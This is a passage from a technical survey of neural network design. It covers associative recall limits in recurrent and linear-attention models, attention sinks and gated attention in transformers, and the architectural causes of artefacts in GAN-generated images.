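Trained networks store far fewer pairs. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained single recurrent layers on recall with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values. The layers retrieved about *S*/32 pairs, where *S* is the number of numbers in the state, so a state of 256 numbers held about eight pairs. With 12 bits per value and 16 bits per number, the counting limit for that state would be 341. Enlarging the network but not the state made little difference. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew, which is consistent with interference being the cause.

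In the theory of Koren and colleagues, when many key vectors overlap slightly in random directions, their errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of pairs. They derive from this that the necessary state size is proportional to the number of pairs multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and they prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Increasing the vocabulary from 8,192 tokens (2¹³) to 32,768 (2¹⁵) should therefore raise the number of state entries needed per pair from 32 to about 37, and Lindqvist and Orvieto measured 36.

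### Recall tests as a guide to new designs

Researchers tested recurrent networks on associative recall as early as 2014, and the designers of H3, a state space model published in 2023, also used the task. The Zoology study, published the same year, made it harder. According to Okpekpe and Orvieto, the older test used about 50 different tokens and one question per sequence, while Zoology's version has about 8,000 tokens and several questions. Zoology also connected the test with real text. According to *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), it linked recall to much of the difference in quality between transformers and models that use less computation.

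Zoology looked for recall in real text by counting tokens that complete a rare pair of words already present in the same input, and found that they made up 6.4% of tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto found 1.7% with a similar definition, and attribute part of the difference to using different text and a different tokenizer.

Based, a 2024 design that came out of this research, alternates layers of short convolution with layers of linear attention. Its designers showed that a larger state improves recall but slows the model.

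### Where each architecture joins the key to the value

A recall score shows whether an architecture succeeds but gives little indication of why. For *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) combined the recall test with activation patching. They trained small two-layer networks of seven designs from scratch, each on about 100,000 sequences of 32 pairs followed by one question. They tried five widths per design and chose the best learning rate for each. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights.

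For each test sequence, they replaced the key paired with the answer. For example, A 3 B 7 A could become D 3 B 7 A, which no longer pairs A with 3. They then copied the activation entering the second layer from the original run into the corrupted run, one position at a time. If copying it at the 3 restores the answer, the first layer must already have attached the key to its value, as in an induction head. If copying it at the final A restores the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value by itself. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer for the widest networks, in per cent.

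| Design | Original | Key replaced | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The transformer and Based use induction across two layers. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena (which uses long convolutions) finish the retrieval at the last position within the first layer. H3 and BaseConv (which is built from convolutions) do not learn the task. Further training runs with one layer confirm this difference. Mamba reached 96% accuracy with one layer and 91% with two, while the transformer and Based failed with one.

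Arora and colleagues then shortened Mamba's convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Recall still worked with three or two tokens, but it collapsed when the convolution covered only the current token and when they removed it. The Based model also failed at recall after they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

Patching inside the first layer explained this dependence and changed how Arora and colleagues interpreted the earlier result. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task, the short convolution carried the key to the position of the next key. In the sequence A 3 B 7 A, it carries A to the position of B, where its four-token filter covers both A and 3. The state space part of the layer then does the retrieval. Mamba therefore also associates the key with its value before retrieving it, and they call this induction as well. They had missed it in the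 first round of patching because they intervened only between the layers, after both steps were complete.

Adjacent pairs suit a short filter, so the researchers designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which the distance between key and value varies. Random grammar rules generate a tree-shaped sequence, and the model must name the parent of one symbol in the tree. An English analogue is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer, John, could be any distance from "chicken". Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task, and most designs used the same mechanism as in the first task.

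Without its convolution, Mamba still reached 93.4% on Associative Treecall at the largest width, ahead of the intact Based at 92.2%. Patching showed that Mamba had switched to induction across two layers, like a transformer. Mamba therefore needs the convolution only for the simpler task, at least under this training. Answers in Associative Treecall are also easier to guess, because some pairings are more common than others, so scores on the two tasks are not directly comparable.

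### Learning rates and training distances

Okpekpe and Orvieto blame much of the reported recall gap between transformers and recurrent models on poor training settings. In more than 3,000 training runs, transformers succeeded with a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena went from almost zero to almost perfect recall within a narrow band. The learning rates that Zoology tried could miss this band. Zoology had concluded that recurrent models need a width roughly equal to the sequence length, but with a finer search over learning rates, a two-layer Mamba solved sequences much longer than its width.

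Recall also depends on the shape of the network. On a copying task, a Mamba with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 had 0% accuracy. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy to 16%. Widening the model to 1,408 instead raised it to 100%, with the same number of parameters as the deeper version. A comparison that matches parameters by adding layers therefore puts Mamba at a disadvantage.

From this, Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the two families differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. This is too strong as a general claim, because the counting limit applies to every recurrent model, however well it trains. Their recall sequences contained at most 64 pairs, so the results provide little evidence about inputs that exceed the state's capacity.

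Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found a recall failure that capacity cannot explain. They gave two-layer recurrent networks four pairs, followed by irrelevant tokens and one question. Three recurrent designs scored between 1.4% and 2.3% in all 45 training runs, about the same as guessing (1.9%), whether the sequence had 64, 128 or 256 tokens. A transformer scored 100% on every run. Networks of the same recurrent kinds had recalled many more pairs when there were no irrelevant tokens.

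They then changed only the training examples, so that the distance between the pairs and the question varied at random from zero upwards instead of always being at its maximum. In one network, accuracy at the maximum distance rose from 2.1% to 100%. This same-architecture test rules out the design as the cause of this failure. Success still depended partly on luck. Seven of ten runs with varied distances exceeded 80% accuracy, compared with one of ten runs that kept the distance fixed but asked more questions per sequence. At 512 tokens, a schedule that lengthened the distance at a fixed pace failed in all six runs, while one that lengthened it only when accuracy was high enough succeeded in all six.

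Boesch and Wee suspect that irrelevant tokens overwrite the stored pairs because the network learns too little about what to ignore from a single question at the end. The repair fits this explanation, but they did not test it by patching or ablating the state, and they describe their results as preliminary. Most of the successful networks read the sequence in both directions, which a language model that writes from left to right cannot do, although a one-directional version succeeded in five of ten runs. In a companion study with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method produced good recall of the tokens used in that training, but recall of other tokens stayed at chance.

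### The capacity that language models leave unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto looked for the same problem in ordinary language models. They trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, changing only the type of attention. On most tokens, the recurrent models' prediction loss was within 0.04 nats of the softmax model's. The gap was largest, at 0.52 to 0.85 nats, when a rare word returned at least 512 tokens after its first appearance and followed the same token both times. A gap of that size means that the recurrent models typically gave the correct word 40% to 57% less probability than the softmax model did. When the preceding token was different, the gap was at most 0.20 nats. The weakness is therefore specific to cases where an induction head can use an exact match.

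The state was large enough for much better recall. The researchers used the *S*/36 rule to predict that one layer of these models could hold about 3,600 pairs. Single layers of that size, trained directly on recall, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs with DeltaNet and 3,018 with plain linear attention.

They also tested whole models on copying. Each model was given a passage of natural text twice. During the second pass, it always received the correct previous tokens, so it could guess some words without remembering the first copy. For passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model predicted 95.4% of the repeated tokens and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet was right about half the time, hardly more often than without an earlier copy. Further training on copying raised this to 99.8% with the same architecture and state size, but the model's accuracy on text without an earlier copy fell from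 49.4% to 22.4%.

Gentler changes kept most of the language ability. One repeated some sentences later in the same training text, at a rate of 10%. The other gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with the full context than with a short window of at most 512 tokens. If Δ is the improvement in log-probability, the weight is

*w* = min(*e*^Δ, 5) when Δ > 1, and 1 otherwise

with a further condition that the short window must already contain at least 128 tokens. Using both changes during the last fifth of training improved the recurrent models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points, and at answering questions by 5.2 points. Their average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, worsened by 2.0.

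Kimi Delta Attention, a recurrent design that uses the delta rule, did best when both changes applied throughout training. It then reached 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of a softmax model with ordinary training. Softmax models also improve with the new training, so this comparison somewhat understates the gap. The weighting rule is also limited because it reinforces the use of distant clues only if the model already benefits from them, so it adds nothing for a model that has not yet begun to use them.

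### Short convolutions and layers of softmax attention

This work led to two design changes, each addressing a specific step of recall. Short convolutions join the key to the value, and softmax attention layers restore a separate memory entry for each token.

The benefit of the convolution depends on how the model is trained. Arora and colleagues found that Mamba fails at plain associative recall without the convolution, but Okpekpe and Orvieto report that a one-layer Mamba scores 98% without it and 99% with it. Among other differences, Okpekpe and Orvieto trained for 50 passes through the data instead of 16 and asked several questions per sequence, so their networks received much more feedback.

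Boesch and Wee examined the disagreement using networks whose states all had 1,024 entries. On sequences of 32 pairs, adding a short convolution improved a variant of DeltaNet from 52% to 98% and a simplified Mamba-2 from 15% to 59%. The convolution added about 500 parameters and did not enlarge the state. After they tuned the learning rate, the DeltaNet variant reached 87% without the convolution and almost 100% with it, so most of the convolution's apparent benefit to that model had come from poor tuning. The simplified Mamba-2 never exceeded 17% without the convolution at any learning rate. That supports Arora and colleagues, but this network also trained less well than the official Mamba-2, so the dispute about Mamba itself remains open.

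Hybrid models consist mostly of recurrent layers, with a softmax attention layer every few layers to restore a memory that grows with the input. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) compared different proportions of the two layer types on RULER, a benchmark of retrieval from long inputs. Purely recurrent models scored about 0.1 to 0.35, and a model with only softmax attention scored about 0.42. Most designs with three recurrent layers for every softmax layer came close to that score or exceeded it, though only a quarter of their layers had a growing memory. General language performance hardly changed with the proportion, so a developer who measured only that would see no reason to add softmax layers.

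Released models now use such mixtures. Qwen3.5 has the three-to-one proportion, and the Granite-4.0-H models have four softmax layers out of 40. Zeng, Feng and Chen (*Who Asks, Who Answers*, 2026) studied what each kind of layer contributes to recall. Each of their prompts listed eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value for one key. They truncated the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B after each layer in turn. Recall stayed at chance until they included the twentieth layer, a softmax layer. With that layer, the model's margin over chance rose to two thirds of the full model's.

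The recurrent layers determine what that softmax layer retrieves. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on two prompts with the same list but different questions. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers just before the softmax layer from the first run into the second, at the final position only. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the first question instead of the second. Copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect.

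Removing those three layers cut the softmax layer's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss. Smaller models could not make up for it, and accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the Granite model with 1 billion parameters. A developer who wants to shrink a hybrid therefore cannot assume the recurrent layers are unimportant for recall.

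Further training can also damage recall in a hybrid. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes the loss of long-range recall after fine-tuning on written reasoning steps and stresses the need to preserve where the few softmax layers attend.

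## Surplus attention in transformers and the designs that remove it

In the softmax attention layers of transformers and hybrids, each head's weights always sum to one, so a head has no direct way to ignore every token, even when none of the earlier ones are relevant. Trained models place most of the surplus weight on a position with little relevant content, usually the first token. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. Some consider it a flaw that designers should remove, while others think it is useful.

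### Why a head cannot attend to nothing

Softmax turns a head's scores *s* into weights *a*:

*a*_j = *e*^(*s*_j) / Σ *e*^(*s*_k), summed over all positions *k* so far

Suppose a head responds to apostrophes, and the text so far contains none, only a first token and four ordinary tokens. If all five have a score of 0, each receives 20% of the weight. Lowering every score to −100 doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. If the ordinary tokens each have the value 10 and the first token has the value 0, the head adds 8 to the running total even though no apostrophe is present.

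Now suppose the first token's score is 5. Since *e*⁵ is about 148.4 and each of the other four tokens contributes *e*⁰ = 1, the first token receives 148.4 / 152.4, or 97.4%, of the weight. The other four share 2.6%, so the head adds only 0.26. If one of those four were an apostrophe with a score of 10, the apostrophe would still receive 99.3% of the weight. The first token's high score therefore nearly silences the head when nothing matches, but still lets it respond to a real match.

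The switch requires a high attention score and a small value vector at the same position, and real models have both. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors have much smaller norms than those of other tokens. The key still gets a high score because it points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

### The diagnosis, from 2023 to 2024

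The founding studies are now history, and newer models have replaced the ones they examined, but the later redesigns build on them.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) studies how language models can process endless text with limited memory. The obvious method is to keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With the last 1,024 tokens of a book in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the last 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

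The small example shows why deleting the first token does so much damage. Without that token, the four ordinary tokens each receive 25% of the attention, and the head adds 10 to the running total instead of 0.26.

Xiao and colleagues also trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch. They trained one with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and it needed only that token in memory alongside the recent ones. Another used off-by-one softmax, which adds 1 to the denominator so that the attention weights can sum to less than one. It still relied on its first tokens, and its perplexity rose from about 18 to 29,214 when the researchers dropped them from memory.

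Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that at most four of some 40,000 activations in LLaMA2-7B's hidden states were far larger than the rest, with values up to 2,622 against a median of 0.2. These massive activations always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Attention in later layers concentrated on the same tokens.

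Setting the four numbers to zero reduced average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, while zeroing four numbers of ordinary size had no effect. Zero is far from anything these positions normally contain, so this result shows only that the model depends on the four numbers. When Sun and colleagues instead set them to their averages over many texts, accuracy stayed at 69%. So the model needs large constants at these positions but does not use the small differences between inputs.

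They concluded that the model was using an ordinary token to build a bias, a fixed term that does not depend on the input. They then trained a small GPT-2 model with such a term built in, as an additional learned key and value in every attention head. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations. A GPT-2 model with an extra starting token, as in the streaming study, still developed them.

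Massive activations make a model harder to compress. If a program stores activations as 8-bit numbers on one scale from −2,622 to 2,622, neighbouring values are about 20 apart, and a typical activation of 0.2 rounds to zero. Massive activations can also exceed the range of a number format. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), activations in Google's Gemma 3 passed the limit of 16-bit floating-point numbers, about 65,500, which produced infinite values and unusable gradients.

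### Matching artefacts in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes each patch as a token. The models discussed here analyse images and do not generate them. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images. The spots came from about 2% of the patches, whose output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the rest. Most of these patches lay in uniform background areas, where neighbouring patches look alike.

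Linear probes showed that these outlier patches had lost local information. A probe identified an ordinary patch's position in the image 42% of the time, but an outlier's only 23% of the time. Outliers contained more information about the whole image. A probe identified the type of aircraft in a picture 79% of the time from a single outlier, compared with 17% from a single ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

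"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes adding a few learned tokens, called registers, which correspond to no image patch and are discarded at the end. The outliers disappeared in models trained with registers. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, rose slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. But the object-finding score fell from 38.8 to 37.1 for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions.

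Sun and colleagues questioned the explanation by replacing every register's activations, in every layer of DINOv2 models with registers, with averages over 10,000 images. The registers then carried no information about the current image, yet ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and changed by at most 0.2 points in the smaller ones. The registers therefore appear to act as fixed biases, at least for classification. The probe results could still be correct, since they came from outlier patches in models without registers, but Darcet and colleagues did not test whether DINOv2 used the information they detected with their probes.

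Later work supports the simpler interpretation. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that adding a single register to an already trained model provides most of the benefit of several, and suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold large activations. Registers have nevertheless become standard. *ViT-5* (2026), a vision transformer design, includes four by default.

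### A learned sink in place of the first token

Language models can have a built-in sink that takes up no position in the text. In August 2025, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) described two models with downloadable weights, of 117 and 21 billion parameters, in which every attention head has one additional learned number *b* in the softmax denominator:

*a*_j = *e*^(*s*_j) / (*e*^*b* + Σ *e*^(*s*_k))

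With *b* = 5, the four ordinary tokens from the example still share 2.6% of the weight, but no real token has to receive the other 97.4%. That share goes to the sink, and the program discards it before adding up the values (*Heads of Security*, 2026). Off-by-one softmax is the special case in which *b* is fixed at 0.

The new term has the same effect as a volume control on ordinary attention. If *Z* is the sum of all the *e*^(*s*_k), each new weight equals the ordinary softmax weight multiplied by

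*Z* / (*Z* + *e*^*b*) = σ(ln *Z* − *b*)

where σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) gives the proof. A head whose scores are all low now produces a small output, which ordinary softmax cannot do.

The measured benefit of a learned sink number is small. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) compared models with and without one at four sizes, from 10 to 350 million parameters. Prediction losses without it ranged from 3.0 to 4.2 nats, and adding it lowered them by 0.005 to 0.019. At the largest size, the improvement was 0.010 with a standard error of 0.008, so it may be due to chance.

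The learned number also doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the gpt-oss method in which some heads used the new sink and others continued to attend heavily to the first token. Perplexity did not consistently improve, and the developers left the sink out of their final design. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests why the old pattern may persist. The sink in gpt-oss has no value vector, unlike the one that Sun and colleagues added to GPT-2, so it can absorb attention weight but cannot add a constant to the head's output. A model that needs that constant may still have to build it at the first token.

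### Gated attention

A gate changes the output of a head and leaves the softmax as it is. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants. The best one computes

*Y*′ = *Y* ⊙ σ(*X* · *W*)

where *Y* is the output of the attention heads, *X* holds the normalised activations entering the layer, and *W* is a learned matrix. The symbol ⊙ means that each number in *Y* is multiplied by its own gate value between 0 and 1. If the apostrophe head has an output of 8 and a gate value of 0.03, it adds only 0.24, even though its weights still sum to one. The gate value depends on the current token, so the same head can be open at one position and closed at the next.

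Most of the comparisons used a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The gate reduced average perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761, a drop in loss of about 0.045 nats. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for more attention heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953. A smaller version of the gate, with one value per head and 1.6 million extra parameters, reduced it to 5.792.

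The researchers also trained smaller models of 1.7 billion parameters, narrowing the feed-forward layers to keep the total size equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate had lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130, a difference in loss of about 0.008 nats. But it made training more stable, with far fewer sudden jumps in the loss. In a deeper model trained on one trillion tokens, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 made training fail without a gate, but slightly improved the gated model's perplexity, from 7.101 to 7.078.

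The gate almost eliminated the attention sink. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% in the 15-billion-parameter model, and the largest activations shrank by a factor of 11. Results from several weaker gates help to separate these effects from the improvement in perplexity.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation (average over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
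| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the heads' output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The last gate can never close by more than half and left the sink almost intact, yet it produced nearly half of the full improvement in perplexity. Removing the sink therefore cannot explain all of the gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to added nonlinearity. In an ordinary head, *W*_V is followed directly by *W*_O, so the two act as a single, restricted linear map. A gate between them lets the head compute more varied functions. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports results consistent with this explanation. Adding a gate to models that already had a learned sink lowered the loss by a further 0.004 to 0.009 nats.

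The largest difference appeared on long inputs. Qiu and colleagues first trained their models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens. At that length, the two designs scored almost the same on the RULER retrieval benchmark, 79.8 with the gate and 79.5 without. The researchers then used YaRN, which rescales how a model encodes positions, to extend the limit to 128,000 tokens. At the new limit, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. After the extension, the ordinary model's score at 32,000 tokens also fell to 37.9, while the gated model's fell only to 72.9. The researchers suspect that the sink depends on a particular distribution of attention scores, which YaRN disturbs, but say they have no rigorous explanation.

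### The argument that sinks do useful work

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer replaces part of a token's vector with an average of other vectors. Over many layers, this averaging can make all the vectors so alike that the model can no longer distinguish the tokens. A sink slows this process because a head that attends to the first token adds almost nothing to the other tokens' vectors.

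The paper derives an upper bound on how much a change in one token can affect another. To calculate the bound, multiply the attention weights along each path between the two tokens through the layers, then add up the results for all paths. In the earlier example, a path through two heads contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if the weights are equal, but about 0.00004 if both heads have a sink. Larger models and longer inputs allow more paths, so the theory predicts stronger sinks for both.

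The measurements agree with the prediction. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.8 in the model with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using the same total number of tokens for each model. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and became common in those trained on longer texts.

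In another experiment, the researchers changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and traced the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much more widely when they deleted the special token that marks the beginning of the text. This is weaker evidence that a model needs a sink, because Gemma had learned to rely on that token and removing it puts the network in an unfamiliar state. In one of their own small models, deleting a starting token that had always been present in training raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows how much a finished model depends on its sink, but a model trained without one might have developed another way to limit mixing.

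Gated attention seems to be one way to suppress the output of attention heads. The gate values in Qiu and colleagues' best model averaged only 0.116, so most of what the heads computed never reached the residual stream. The two studies are compatible if a transformer needs to suppress many of its heads and a sink is one of several ways to do it.

### What the 2026 studies add

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax transformers need attention sinks for at least one task. In this task, a trigger token appears somewhere in a sequence. The network must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the first, at the trigger and zero at every other position.

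A softmax layer that gives the ordinary tokens noticeable weight can output zero only if it maps their values to almost nothing. But it needs those values to compute the average at the trigger. A single-layer network whose error approaches zero must therefore give nearly all the weight to the first token, whose content never changes, at every position except the trigger. The theorem is weaker for deeper networks, where it requires a sink in at least one layer at some position. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, solves the task exactly without a sink.

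This is a limit of the architecture, since no training method or data could produce a sink-free solution in that layer. The proof covers an artificial task and networks made only of attention layers. However, Ran-Milo designed the task to imitate real attention heads like one that Barbero and colleagues describe in Gemma 7B. That head, on which the apostrophe head in the small example is modelled, responds sharply after an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest.

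*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks from massive activations. It traces the large values in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early layers, mainly feed-forward layers that strongly amplify one particular direction. Most current transformers normalise the input to each layer but not the running total to which each layer adds its output, so the large values persist until a late layer cancels them. For example, if a token's vector begins (2,600, −1,500, 0.2) and continues with similarly small numbers, dividing it by its length, about 3,000, gives roughly (0.87, −0.50, 0.00007). Almost nothing remains of the token's own content, and later heads receive the same vector in every text, which makes it a convenient sink.

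When Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation, massive activations disappeared but attention sinks remained. They report that a developer can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text. These results revise the 2024 account, in which massive activations caused the concentration of attention. Gating the value vectors had already suggested that sinks don't depend on massive activations, because it cut the largest activations by 88% but left 30% of the attention on the first token.

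During training, attention sinks may cause massive activations, rather than the reverse. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that a sink concentrates the training gradients on one token. A massive activation makes that token's vector very long, and because normalisation divides by the vector's length, this weakens the gradients and keeps training stable. Scaling the value vectors suppressed most of the massive activations but left the sinks in place, as this account predicts.

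The details differ between models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single number in the input to one feed-forward layer controls whether massive activations appear, and that its position is fixed within each model. According to *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026), removing a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query greatly weakens the attention sink. Llama models have sinks without that constant, so a fix aimed at GPT-2's circuit would not carry over to them.

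### Defect or workaround

The sink is best understood as a workaround for an architectural constraint. Heads need a way to contribute nothing, and softmax does not provide one, so the model learns to use the sink instead. The evidence that this does harm is weak for a model that runs at full precision, keeps its first tokens in memory and stays within its training length. The ordinary and gated models scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, and a learned sink gave MiniMax no consistent gain.

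The workaround becomes a defect when it conflicts with another part of the system. Deleting old tokens from memory removes the off switch, and compression handles the accompanying massive activations badly. In vision transformers, the workaround takes up patches that a later program needs to locate objects. Developers who face these problems have a good reason to provide an explicit alternative, but the best one depends on the problem. For example, changing the normalisation may be enough to remove massive activations, while a learned sink number may leave them in place.

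It is less certain that removing sinks helps with long inputs. Qiu and colleagues' long-context experiment compares a model with the full gate to one with no gate. The full gate changes both the sink and the functions that a head can compute, so either change could explain the result. A model whose gate never falls below 0.5 keeps its sink, so extending its context would help separate the two explanations.

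## Tracing visible defects in generated images to network design

Image generators also learn workarounds for constraints in their architecture, and some of these cause visible defects. The best-documented cases come from GANs, which produced the most realistic images until diffusion models overtook them in the early 2020s. Because a visible defect has a position in the image, an analyst can look for unusual activations in the same place.

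### Switching off the units that cause artefacts

A convolutional generator represents an unfinished image as a stack of feature maps, each a grid of numbers. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) treat each feature map as a unit and test what it contributes to the image.

Researchers enlarge a unit's map to the size of the image and mark the positions where it exceeds a threshold. They compare the marked area with the area that a separate network labels as, for example, a table. The score is the area in both divided by the area in either. If the unit marks 300 pixels, the table covers 500 and the two areas share 200, the score is 200 / 600, or 0.33. One unit in a generator of dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, shape and viewpoint.

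This score only measures correlation, so Bau and colleagues also set groups of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and measured how much of each object disappeared or appeared. In a generator of conference rooms, zeroing 20 of the 512 units in one layer removed most of the people, and zeroing other groups of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. The same procedure shrank tables and chairs but rarely removed them.

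To find the causes of artefacts, the researchers looked at the ten images, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated each unit most strongly. In about ten minutes, they picked out 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. Zeroing these units lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID compares real and generated images through the activations of an image classifier, and a lower score is better. Human raters judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% when random units were zeroed.

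The FID figures come from 10,000 images selected because they strongly activated the faulty units, so the improvement on ordinary output was probably smaller. The intervention shows that these units contribute to the artefacts in a finished network. It doesn't explain why training produced them, and the researchers did not retrain the generator with a different design.

### Droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN, a generator NVIDIA introduced in 2018, often produced portraits with blobs that looked like water droplets. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine et al., 2019) reports that a droplet was present in the generator's activations even when it was not obvious in the final image. It first appeared at a resolution of about 64 × 64 and was in every feature map from there on. This was puzzling because the discriminator should have learned to recognise such a regular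 flaw, and training should then have removed it.

"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" traces the droplet-shaped blobs in StyleGAN's images to adaptive instance normalisation. This step subtracts the mean of each feature map, divides the map by its standard deviation, and then rescales it with numbers called styles, which control the appearance of the image. The division erases any difference in strength between the maps, so maps with values of ±1 and ±3 look the same after it.

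A single extreme value restores some control over the strength of the other values. Suppose a 64 × 64 map contains values of ±1 in equal numbers, so its standard deviation is 1. If one of its 4,096 values becomes 640, the standard deviation rises to about 10. Normalisation then shrinks the ordinary values to about ±0.1, while the extreme value remains at about 64 and forms the droplet. Massive activations in transformers affect normalisation similarly, but they dominate the vector of a single token.

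Karras and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis. They observe that in perhaps one image in a thousand, the droplet fails to form and the image is severely corrupted. In the example they show, the facial features are too strong after normalisation and several new droplets form in later layers. This correlation supports the hypothesis, but the stronger evidence is that the droplets disappeared completely when the researchers removed the normalisation step and retrained the network.

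Removing the step entirely has a cost. A style can amplify some maps tenfold or more, and without a correction a user can no longer combine the styles of different images at different scales. The StyleGAN2 design therefore corrects the weights of each convolution instead of the activations:

*w*′_ijk = *s*_i · *w*_ijk

*w*″_ijk = *w*′_ijk / √(Σ *w*′_ijk² + *ε*), summed over all *i* and *k*

Here *s*_i is the style's scale for input map *i*, *j* is the output map, *k* is the position within the filter, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an output map depends on two weights of 3 and 4, the divisor is 5 and the corrected weights are 0.6 and 0.8. A style that doubles the weights to 6 and 8 also doubles the divisor, so the corrected weights stay the same. The divisor depends on the weights and the style but not on the activations, so an extreme activation can no longer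 weaken the rest of its map.

The retrained network produced no droplets, but its FID on portraits only changed from 4.40 to 4.39. A developer who relied on FID alone would not have noticed the repair. A separate study, *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN* (2021), supports the same diagnosis. It also removed the droplets by retraining, but with a different replacement normalisation that mixes the original kind with another in learned proportions.

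Karras and colleagues also diagnosed a lack of capacity in StyleGAN2. The redesigned generator adds up images from several resolutions, so they could measure how much each contributed to the variation in the final pixels. The 1,024 × 1,024 layers contributed little by the end of training, although the researchers had expected them to dominate, and the pictures looked like sharpened 512 × 512 images. The researchers doubled the number of feature maps in the layers from 64 × 64 upwards and retrained. The highest resolution then contributed much more, and FID improved from 3.31 to 2.84. The original StyleGAN improved slightly less with more capacity, from 4.40 to 3.98.

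### Texture that sticks to the pixels

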